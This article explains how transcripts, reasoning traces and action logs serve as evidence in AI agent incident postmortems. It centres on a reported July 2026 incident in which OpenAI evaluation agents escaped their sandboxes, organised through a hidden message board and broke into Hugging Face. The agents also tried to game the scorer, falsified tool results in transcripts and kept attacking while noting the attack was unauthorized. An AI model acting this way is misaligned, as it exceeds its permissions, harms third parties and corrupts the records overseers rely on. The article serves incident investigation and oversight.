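# Agent transcripts and reasoning traces as evidence in incident postmortems

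## Incident postmortems and the records an AI agent leaves

A postmortem is a written account of what happened in an incident, why it happened, what effect it had, and what will change. Engineers who run large online services have written them for years, mostly about outages, and companies now also write them about AI agents. An agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can write text and also take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. An agent incident is an event in which the agent caused harm, or acted outside its permitted scope in a way that could have caused harm. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, over several days. The evaluation group METR (2026) investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises.

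Many agents write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and that text often survives the incident. An investigator can therefore read what looks like the agent's own account, written at the time, of why it acted as it did. It is harder to judge how far to trust that account.

### The parts of a postmortem

*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's first book on site reliability engineering (its term for keeping services running), lists three aims for a postmortem: documenting the incident, understanding all the contributing causes, and putting preventive measures in place. Google advises teams to decide in advance which events call for a postmortem. The usual ones include outages above a set threshold, any data loss, and monitoring failures.

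The company also publishes its template. Google's *Example Postmortem* fills it in for a made-up outage, in which a search engine for Shakespeare's works fails after the discovery of a lost sonnet. The one-sentence summary describes 66 minutes of downtime during a surge of interest. The impact entry gives an estimate of 1.21 billion lost queries and no lost revenue. The detection entry records that a monitoring system detected the errors and paged the engineer on call. Each follow-up action has a type (such as "prevent" or "mitigate") and a named owner, and most of the repairs have a number in the bug tracker. A timeline covers events minute by minute from the first news report to the end of the incident.

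The template lists the trigger and the root cause separately. In the Shakespeare case, the root cause was an old bug that made the program fail to release a small resource whenever someone searched for a word that appears nowhere in Shakespeare. Such searches were rare, so nobody noticed. The trigger was an 88-fold jump in traffic from people searching for a word that occurs only in the new sonnet. Removing the trigger would have ended that outage but left the bug in place. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017, shows how much triggers and root causes can differ. New program releases triggered 37 percent of outages and configuration changes another 31 percent, but the most common root causes were faults in the software itself, at 41 percent, and failures in the development process, at 20 percent. Most incidents have several causes,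 so "contributing causes" is a safer term than "root cause".

One line of the timeline matters more than the rest for what follows. At 15:18 an engineer finds evidence in the server logs that the program has run out of the resource, then opens the code and confirms that the leak exists. The log suggests a cause and the code settles it. (The template files the helpful log entries under "Where we got lucky".)

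### The agent loop and its records

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works, and other agents follow much the same pattern. The software around the model, called the scaffold, first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions from the companies involved (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, facts about the machine, and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and, before it acts or answers, writes text addressed to itself, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. It then either replies to the user or requests a tool call, such as a command to open a file. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and queries the model again. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a closing message instead of another request.

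Anthropic gives an example in its documentation for developers who build agents on its Claude models. Asked to fix some failing tests, the agent runs the tests and sees three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again, and reports that all three pass. If the scaffold refuses a tool call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries another way, so the record also includes blocked attempts.

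Investigators use "action log" for the tool calls and their results, and "transcript" for the full record of one run: instructions, reasoning trace, tool calls, results and messages. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts each transcript from the institute's own tests at the equivalent of dozens of pages.

The environment state, which is separate from the transcript, is the condition of the systems the agent could reach: files, credentials, permissions, network access and other agents. Investigators can also check the agent's closing message against it. For example, Anthropic's guide to testing agents describes a booking agent that ends by saying it has reserved a flight. Investigators would need to check the airline's database to confirm that the reservation exists.

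| Step | Record it can leave | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions go in | System prompt, user's request, tool descriptions | Deploying company; model developer |
| Model reasons | Raw reasoning trace | Model developer |
| | Summary or encrypted copy of the trace | Deploying company, if it kept one |
| Model requests a tool call | Tool name and exact command | Deploying company; model developer |
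| Scaffold runs or blocks the call | Permission decision, output, errors | Deploying company; tool provider, for its own service |
| Model writes a closing message | Text of the message | Deploying company; user |
| Effects outside the loop | State of the affected systems, and their own logs | Whoever runs those systems, often the injured party |

The model developer in this table trained the model and, for most leading models, runs it on its own servers. The deploying company operates the agent. A tool provider runs an outside service that the agent calls. The injured party may have had no dealings with any of them, and may see only odd requests arriving at its servers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) observes that a deployer can generally see all of an agent's inputs and outputs, while a tool provider sees only the traffic to its own service. It adds that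 the deployer's logs are better for working out how a tool affected the agent, and the provider's for working out what the tool did.

The reasoning trace is now the main part of an agent's record that the deployer cannot fully see. According to Anthropic's customer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw trace, the text as the model wrote it. Customers can request a summary written by a different model. On the newer models, the default is an empty field and an encrypted copy of the trace that the customer cannot read. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, with summaries only on request. After an incident, a deployer that never requested summaries may therefore have every command its agent ran but none of its reasoning in readable form.

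Records also expire. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, noted that Anthropic then kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its rules. Some customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing. For those customers, as Bolin explains, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data, so reading an old trace would require both the company's key and any encrypted text the customer had saved.

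A saved transcript may not show everything an investigator needs. When a run exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the run may be lost in this process. An investigator who finds a clear prohibition early in the transcript therefore still has to check whether the model could see it when it acted later. Agents can also hand subtasks to other agents and receive only a final answer, so the main transcript doesn't show how those agents reached their answers. Completeness is the share of the relevant activity that the collected records capture. Integrity is a separate property, which is whether the records are accurate and unaltered.

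### An invented example: the wrong folder

Suppose a small architecture firm runs an agent on its shared drive. An employee wants some old material cleared out, and the agent takes five steps.

1. It lists the drive and finds three folders: "archive", unchanged for two years; "archive-old", changed that morning; and "current".
2. It opens a text file in "archive", in which the office manager has asked colleagues to check with her before removing anything.
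3. It measures how much space each folder takes up.
4. It deletes "archive".
5. It tells the employee that the old archive is gone.

The employee had meant "archive-old". The other folder held the firm's only copies of its signed contracts. Under Google's criteria, losing data is enough to call for a postmortem.

An investigator who has only the action log can tell which command destroyed the contracts and when, and can see that the office manager's request reached the model two steps before the deletion. The investigator would naturally conclude that the agent ignored a plain warning and should be replaced with a different one.

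The prompt shifts any blame towards the employee and the firm's IT contractor, who each wrote part of it. The employee had typed "delete the old archive", which could mean either folder. The contractor's system prompt told the agent to finish its tasks without asking for confirmation, so the agent was not supposed to ask which folder the employee meant.

Next the investigator looks at the environment state. A backup program had rewritten every file in "archive-old" that morning, so the older folder had the newer date. The agent's account had permission to delete anything on the drive, and the drive kept no recoverable copies. The misleading date could explain the agent's choice of folder. The permissions and the missing copies explain why one bad choice caused a permanent loss, and the firm should fix both regardless of what else the investigation finds.

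It is still unclear how the model treated the warning. It might have thought the office manager's note was about another folder, or given the note no weight. Suppose the reasoning trace just before step 4 reads roughly as follows: "archive" has not changed in two years, so it must be the old one; the office manager asked for a check first, but the instructions rule out questions; go ahead. The contractor's sentence ruling out questions then appears to be why the warning failed, and rewriting it becomes the first follow-up action. A different trace with the same commands would have led to a different first action.

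The firm could test this explanation by running the model again from the recorded conditions, either unchanged or with one thing altered. If the firm removes the contractor's sentence and the agent stops to ask, the firm has evidence for the explanation other than the agent's own words.

### Why ordinary software leaves nothing like the trace

A real case from Google resembles the invented one. *Postmortem Culture*, a later chapter in Google's workbook with the same title as the first, describes a failure in an automated process for retiring servers. Engineers ran the process on one rack of machines, and part of it failed, so they ran it again. By then the list of machines to retire was empty. The program treated the empty list as "no filter" instead of "no machines", and within minutes it had wiped the disks of every server of that type worldwide. Reinstalling them took two days.

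The reason for the erasure is in a few lines of code that any engineer can read, and the same empty list would produce the same result again. An AI model has no such lines. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, and an investigator cannot look up the one responsible for a deleted folder. An agent postmortem therefore has a running commentary that conventional software never produces, but it lacks the source code that the engineer in the Shakespeare example used to confirm her suspicion. I don't think the commentary makes up for that loss.

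In a conventional postmortem, the closest thing to an agent's reasoning trace is what people wrote to each other at the time, and Google recommends linking the unedited chat logs. But engineers write most of those messages while repairing the damage, and someone who types a wrong command seldom writes down the reason beforehand.

The lack of a reasoning trace can stall a real investigation. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. They write that the public advisories don't show whether the model mistook the hidden commands for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They list the reasoning trace among the records investigators would need to determine which happened.

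### Three difficulties

There is good reason to doubt the faithfulness of a reasoning trace, which is the degree to which it reflects what produced the model's behaviour. When Anthropic first discussed showing Claude's reasoning to users, it reported that models "very often make decisions based on factors that they don't explicitly discuss". If the trace in the folder example left out the real reason for the deletion, the firm would rewrite a harmless sentence and leave the fault in place.

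A blameless review looks for the conditions behind an error and does not punish people for reporting their part in it. Google asks postmortem writers to assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. It is not obvious that reviewers should extend this assumption to a model that mentions a warning in its trace and then proceeds anyway. The transcript also makes it harder to keep the review blameless for the people involved, because it records the employee's vague request and the contractor's instruction word for word.

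The last difficulty is confidentiality. A transcript can contain users' messages, private files and passwords, but Google keeps anything that might identify a user out of even its internal postmortems. Developers also have their own reasons to withhold raw traces. Anthropic, for example, has warned that attackers could study visible reasoning to find ways around a model's safeguards. Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs in the incident report and giving fuller ones to investigators who ask. Readers of the report would then depend on extracts that the developer or the deploying company selected.

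## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and its two reports

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote it after OpenAI invited them to study the agents' transcripts. The reports agree on the outline of the incident, but they rest on different evidence and conflict in a few places.

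### The evaluation

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can attack software. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. An automated scorer marks the attempt. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it ran them without the filters that stop customers from using them for serious hacking.

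OpenAI relied on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, to contain the agents. The agents had no direct internet access and no approved way to contact each other, but they could install software packages from Artifactory, a JFrog storage service that OpenAI ran on its own systems. Artifactory was connected to the internet, and all the agents shared a single copy of it.

The agents in the attack ran on two models. METR estimates that about 95 percent used a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5 percent used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents. The published accounts use three names for it. It is the "internal-only research model" in OpenAI's technical report, "HPIM" (for "highly persistent internal model") in METR's report, and "Internal Model 1"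 in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post that the company released alongside its technical report.

### Early signs, May to July

The behaviour behind the attack first appeared in training, about two months earlier. According to OpenAI, on 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet task needed files from the internet, which it could not reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, but left a file there. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, deliberately wrote a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board. Posting notes required no hacking, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them write files. By 26 May agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

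OpenAI's staff saw parts of this at the time. In late May, one team noticed several cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

A day before that alert, agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI's responders learned this only after heavy agent traffic brought the service down on 4 July. They rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

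### The attack, 8 to 13 July

METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new round of ExploitGym runs. Late on 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible. It had already found that it could create folders in Artifactory, and it wrote a request for help in a folder's name, where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

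The agents soon began to discuss cheating. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without attacking the target. They did not submit it because they had read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to expect that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents spent the next few days trying to get around one. OpenAI notes in its post that this effort did not improve their scores.

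One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], did much of the organising. (The bracket replaces part of the name that OpenAI wanted kept private.) It sent hundreds of assignments, and many recipients passed parts of their work on to others. Some agents tried to replace their target programs with easier ones. Others looked for ways to alter the record of their actions, or to learn how the scorer worked. On 9 July agents also took over a computing environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal had rented, which gave them freer access to the internet.

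This work led the agents to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other models' test runs. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal files, and by the afternoon another agent had run its own commands there. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part.

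OpenAI found that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from one compromised process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

METR counts about 1,200 agents that used the main message board and about 700 that joined the attack. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, roughly 63,000 of them messages. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 percent of the board's traffic concerned Hugging Face.

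### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only because agents were also attacking OpenAI. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of one of the machines Artifactory ran on.

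On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its own clean-up. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

### Two accounts compared

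| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Dates covered | April to July 2026 | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Main evidence | OpenAI's system records; its reviews of past training and evaluation runs | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces; a copy of the message board |
| Quoted reasoning | Almost none | Dozens of extracts, some of them paraphrased |
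| Main subjects | Technical timeline, lessons for security and alignment, action plan | What the agents did, how they worked together and what reasons they gave |
| Outside its scope | None stated | Training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, the attack on OpenAI's own systems |

"Alignment" in the table means getting a model to act as its developer intends.

METR's report is the better source on what the agents wrote about the attack as they carried it out. Many noted that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the break-in was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR also searched its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. OpenAI's technical report doesn't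 mention that agents recognized these limits, although the companion post quotes one that called the attack "arguably unauthorized".

The two reports also give different reasons for the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", with Hugging Face as one place to find them. METR concludes that learning about the scorer seemed to matter more. It had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled about 60 percent as mainly interested in the scorer and roughly 30 percent as mainly interested in solutions or records of other agents' runs. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. Still, the order of events supports its conclusion, since the agents could calculate their flags before any of them had a Hugging Face login. OpenAI's companion post comes close to the same view. It describes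 agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag, because of what they expected from the scorer.

Only METR describes in detail how far agents with separate tasks went to help each other. Some acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little computing budget left and pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' chances of passing. One coordinator asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath", and the volunteer decided to go ahead.

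Reasoning traces can also change how a log entry is interpreted. OpenAI's timeline puts the first post on the new message board at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, when an agent created a folder in Artifactory. METR dates the first real message to about 23:00. The traces indicate that the agent that started the board spent the hours in between testing what Artifactory would allow, and only later thought of using folder names as messages. The folder in OpenAI's entry was probably one of those tests, which look much the same as messages in the log.

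### What only OpenAI could describe

METR agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident or the training of the models, so OpenAI's account is the main source on all three. OpenAI attributes the security failure largely to Artifactory, a package store. Many research workloads used the same login for it, and previously unknown flaws in the software let agents use it to reach the internet. OpenAI already had AI systems that read the reasoning traces of its internal coding agents and flagged bad behaviour, but it admits that it did not run them on these evaluations.

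The history of the response also comes from OpenAI. METR's report mentions the outage in July but not the team that saw the message board in May or the decision on 27 June to let the run continue.

OpenAI reviewed old training runs and found that it had rewarded some of the behaviour it later saw in the attack. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time on a site that offered no way to set one. It took control of the underlying machine and changed the time from there. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

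OpenAI also believes the message boards grew out of legitimate training. It teaches some models to divide work through an official collaboration tool, and agents without the tool improvised their own channels. This explanation is plausible, but the published support is a few charts and examples, and METR had no chance to check it.

The action plan covers stricter isolation of agents, wider monitoring of reasoning traces, changes to training, and faster incident response. Its most concrete rule is that staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the company has been improving its monitoring with this incident in mind, so that result is only weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one.

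### Conflicts and criticism

Some of the disagreements between the reports are small. OpenAI counts 14 Hugging Face logins found on 10 July, while METR mentions two. Others affect the account of the attack. METR describes the attack as winding down from early on 12 July, when a large group of agents stopped at the same moment for reasons it could not establish. In OpenAI's timeline, agents were still collecting credentials from Hugging Face that afternoon and copied its private source code shortly after midnight. METR was mainly tracking messages and active agents, which are poor measures of damage because the remaining agents could do a lot of harm without posting much.

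OpenAI's and METR's accounts of the records also conflict. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors, but METR found falsified tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts OpenAI gave it.

OpenAI's report drew criticism for what it left out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it less technical than Hugging Face's 29 July postmortem, which includes code and evidence from the company's systems. OpenAI published no code and omitted both the prompt it had given the agents and the agents' messages that its staff had shown at Black Hat, a security conference, in early August. The companion post fills part of this gap with more than a dozen snippets of reasoning and several messages from the board. METR describes what the instructions in the prompt required but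 does not reproduce them.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses mainly on the missed warnings. OpenAI's technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its post says "should have" instead, which concedes a mistake that the report does not. Neither OpenAI publication explains why the on-call staff thought the June run was safe to continue.

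METR lists most of the weaknesses of its own report. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the text. The investigators had six days on site and far more material than they could read, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR also told Forlini that learning how the scorer worked was "the main reason" for the attack. In the report, it wrote more cautiously that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by this.

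The two reports are not independent. OpenAI gave METR the transcripts and a copy of the message board, commented on METR's drafts, and drew on METR's findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but it took some technical details of the break-in from timelines by OpenAI and Hugging Face. Agreement between the reports is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. The best outside check on the break-in is Hugging Face's own records, which OpenAI did not select.

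## Action logs: recording what the agent did and testing the record

The action log, which records tool calls and their results, is usually the strongest evidence in an agent postmortem because it can often be checked against other people's systems that recorded the same actions. But a log can lack details an investigator needs or cover only a fraction of the activity, and in the July 2026 incident some entries were false.

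### What an action log needs

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Exact call, with all its arguments | What did the agent do, and to which file, account or server? |
| Exact result | Did the action work, and what did the agent learn from it? |
| Time | Which event came first, and when could someone have stepped in? |
| Model version | Which model chose the action? |
| Run and parent-run identifiers | Which agent acted, and which agent or program started it? |
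| Credential used | With whose permission did the agent act, and where else might the same login appear? |

In the invented case of the architecture firm, the right command and the disastrous one differ by four characters, "-old", so a log that recorded only "deleted a folder" would be useless for telling which one the agent ran.

An action log should record the result of each call as well as the call itself. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report lists three attempts on 6 July to reach outside web addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory, the package store at the centre of the incident. All three returned an error, and the first success came at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. An investigator who saw only the calls would date the agents' return to the internet about 35 hours too early.

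The model field also helps investigators avoid attributing actions to the wrong model. On 19 July, agents running on a third OpenAI model, also unreleased, found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator control. An investigator who didn't know which model was running would probably have blamed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

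OpenAI's shared Artifactory login shows why credentials should be separate. The account name in Artifactory's records was not enough to identify which run made a request. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads when it rebuilt the service.

A parent-run identifier records only official delegation, in which one agent or program starts another. In this incident, the agents on the message board recruited each other, which a parent field would not have recorded. When METR sampled 30 of them at random, nine had at some point taken on work that traced back to the coordinator PHASEONE[big]. METR had to recover the chain of command by matching each agent's messages with the agents that read them.

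OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many companies use to record what their software does, covers most of the fields in the table. It records each operation as a "span" with a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of the span that started it, so anyone with all the spans can rebuild the tree of operations. Its conventions for generative AI, which were still in development in late 2025, add standard names for the model, the agent, the tool and the individual tool call. In those conventions, a tool's arguments and results were optional because they can contain private data, and there was no field for the credential used for a tool call. A deployer that accepted the defaults might know that its agent ran a shell command at 14:02 but not which command.

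Many OpenTelemetry users also keep only a sample of their traces to save on storage. Sampling is sensible for finding slow web pages, but it is a bad default for agents because the one harmful run may be among the discarded traces.

OpenTelemetry can also attach an identifier to a request sent to another company's service, which lets the two companies match their logs later. An agent that breaks into a server is unlikely to include one, so the victim has to rely on whatever its own systems recorded.

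### Logs held by other parties

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, drew on a log of more than 17,000 attacker events. From this log, the company could already reconstruct a timeline and list the credentials the intruder had touched, but it could not tell which model was behind the attack.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) later gave a much fuller account. It is dated 27 July, two days before the date given in Forlini's article. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security writer Schneier (2026), quotes the report's summary at length. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the rented Modal environment they were using as a base, while shutting them out of it. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions, matched them to commands, and compared them with its own server logs. The agents had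 encrypted many of their payloads, and Hugging Face used AI models to decipher most of them.

This reconstruction is more credible because it was compared with records from Hugging Face's own servers. The agents had full control of the rented environment and could in principle have altered any log stored there, but a false entry about Hugging Face would also have had to match those records to escape detection.

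Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated companion to the timeline, gives the exact count as 17,613 actions and shows a spike on the third day, 11 July. METR found that message board traffic peaked the same day. Because Hugging Face counted commands and METR counted messages, their agreement gives some support to METR's account of the timing.

Hugging Face's recovered actions match OpenAI's timeline less closely. They begin at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, six hours before OpenAI says its agents first ran code in the Modal environment, at 08:30. Hugging Face also counted ordinary submissions to the program hosted there, and the earliest entries may be some of these. OpenAI's time for the first code may also be too late.

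Hugging Face's records showed less clearly who acted and why. The summary refers to "the agent" throughout, but METR counts about 700 attackers. The summary also infers that the agent wanted to steal test solutions, while the reasoning in METR's transcripts points more towards learning how the scorer worked. An intruder's commands can be consistent with both aims, and the victim seldom has other evidence.

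OpenAI says the matching credentials, the matching server address and an account with an outside storage service linked the two companies' investigations. If neither company had logged credentials and addresses, they would have taken longer to realise they were investigating the same attack.

More evidence remained on the public internet for over two months. In September 2026, researchers from the startup Parse and several other groups released Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which began with a link-shortening service. Agents had used the service to create almost a million links, each containing a fragment of code and the address of the next fragment. The researchers followed the chains and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of attack code. Hugging Face had not known about this list of links, but it told the researchers that the code duplicated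 material it already had.

That suggests Hugging Face's evidence is complete, although Hugging Face made the comparison itself. Like any log without results, the fragments show only what the agents prepared to run, so an investigator needs the target's records to find out what worked.

### METR's completeness test

OpenAI chose which transcripts METR received, and METR could not tell from the transcripts alone how many were missing. It needed a second record of the same events. The message board provided one, because each message an agent posted was recorded both on the board and in the agent's own transcript.

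The test in its final form had four steps.

1. Take the copy of the board, which had about 1.2 million entries, and set aside the fragments of files. About 63,000 ordinary messages remain.
2. Draw 100 of the messages from 7 to 13 July at random.
3. For each one, search every transcript for the tool call that posted it. METR gave this job to AI agents and told them to try other methods if the first search failed.
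4. Count the messages whose author turned up.

A complete transcript set includes the writer of every message, so if half the messages have no writer in the set, about half the searches for a writer will fail.

| Transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| About 80, in late July | A selected set | No test yet |
| About 285, from the end of July | By searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address | 3 of 15 attack-related messages traced, then 6 after a closer search |
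| About 1,300, in mid-August | By adding the ExploitGym runs of the two models that mentioned the message board | 99 of 100 messages traced to an agent |

METR first ran the test in early August, on the set of about 285. It judged that 15 of its 100 random messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and it identified who wrote three of them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and identified who wrote six. OpenAI then repeated the test with a sample of 2,000 messages. It kept the roughly 300 that were clearly about the attack and traced 25 percent of them. Allowing for missed matches, the true share was probably a little higher, and OpenAI's overall figure was roughly 30 percent.

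A confidence interval shows how precisely a sample of 15 can estimate the true share. The exact method for a 95 percent interval sets the lower end at the share for which a count at least as high as the one observed would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. It sets the upper end at the share for which a count at least as low would be equally rare.

| Sample | Share traced | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
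| 3 of 15 | 20 percent | 4 to 48 percent |
| 6 of 15 | 40 percent | 16 to 68 percent |
| 99 of 100 | 99 percent | 94.6 to 99.97 percent |

With three successes in 15, METR could say that it was probably missing more than half of the activity. Six successes would not have supported that claim, because the interval runs well past 50 percent. OpenAI's larger sample settled the question, with an interval of roughly 20 to 30 percent around its raw figure. These intervals account for chance in which messages were drawn but not for mistakes in the search, and the search mistakes behind the jump from three to six made as much difference as a large sampling error would.

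On the final set, the search found the exact tool call behind 93 messages. For six more it found the agent but not the action, and for one it found nothing. (METR's breakdown of those six adds up to seven, so it may have counted one message twice.) Three of the messages went up as much as three and a half hours after their senders' transcripts ended, which suggests that those transcripts broke off early. Two came from an agent whose container, the computing environment it worked in, had reset to an earlier state. The reset wiped the recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it, but the messages stayed on the board. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had found messages it did not remember sending.

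METR therefore believes that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90 percent of it. The first figure is slightly stronger than a sample of 100 supports, since the interval starts just below 95 percent. The second is consistent with the 93 exact matches, and a separate estimate put the loss from container resets alone at 3 to 4 percent.

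Even with a larger sample, the test would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, because OpenAI assembled most of the final set by searching for transcripts that mentioned the board, and METR then used the board to check the set. METR did find agents exchanging files through an outside service and through Hugging Face datasets, though its scans suggested that these channels carried a small minority of the communication.

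The result is also limited to a single week. METR saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July. OpenAI told METR that the rebuild had erased the earlier messages, but wrote in its own report that staff had preserved the old server's storage, so at least some of them may survive. For that earlier period, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that it was missing no critical steps.

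The extra transcripts changed METR's conclusions. In its first draft, on 1 August, METR said it could not draw confident conclusions. The draft of 7 August had much more on how the agents reasoned about the limits of their task, but METR still did not know how sophisticated their cooperation was and warned that it might be missing important events. METR needed the final set of transcripts to put the large joint projects in order and discover that some agents had falsified records. It also learned that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage in one of the projects, was the name of the agent running several of them.

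METR was willing to publish findings based on the smaller set as long as it could describe what was missing, and OpenAI at first chose this option because gathering the rest would take time. After the test measured how much was missing, OpenAI collected the larger set and invited METR back. Outside investigators should run a test like this on their first day, while they can still ask for more.

### Working out when each action happened

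The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not supply those times within the time and computing power available. Without them, METR could read what each agent did but could not tell which of two agents did something first.

METR reconstructed the times from moments when an agent saw the current time, either by running a command that printed the date or by receiving a web page with the time attached, often over an internet connection it was not supposed to have. METR then spaced the steps between these moments evenly. If an agent saw the time 10:00 at step 40 and 10:30 at step 100, the method puts step 60, a third of the way along, at 10:10. But if step 41 was a slow command that took 25 minutes, step 60 happened at about 10:27.

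METR checked the method by hiding known times and estimating each one from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 percent of the estimates fell within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. METR points out that this test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and each hidden one usually had another close by. METR also obtained exact times from OpenAI for 20 actions. Half were fixed points, which were accurate to within seconds, and half were estimates, which were accurate to within a few minutes.

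That is good enough for an hourly chart of the attack, but it won't always settle which agent did something first. METR credits one agent with the first widely adopted version of a technique, but three others seem to have managed something similar shortly before. METR isn't sure why the earlier versions weren't adopted, and says one possible explanation is that its times are wrong. With a timestamp on each tool call, METR wouldn't have had to estimate the times.

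### False entries and later changes

METR found that agents had deliberately falsified some tool results in about 7 percent of the transcripts. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that no attempt it observed affected its graders' or monitors' logs. Both could be true if the graders and monitors read a different record from the one METR received, but METR guessed that a grader checking for cheating would have read transcripts like the ones METR received. OpenAI's statement also covers only the attempts it observed. METR's finding is safer to rely on because it counted at least 96 affected transcripts.

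The forgeries probably did little damage to the account of the attack. All the ones METR noticed were minor, obvious tests. METR looked for subtler ones and found none, but it could not rule them out because a good forgery is hard to spot. OpenAI attested that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and METR saw no sign that it had.

Agents may also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator control of the cluster that ran it. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages and fail, but it had no transcripts from 19 July and could not rule out that some succeeded that day.

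A hash-chained log is designed to expose such changes. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing even one letter gives a different code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry depends on that entry and the previous code. In a toy version using the five steps from the architecture firm, each code is the last two digits of the number of letters in the entry plus three times the previous code.

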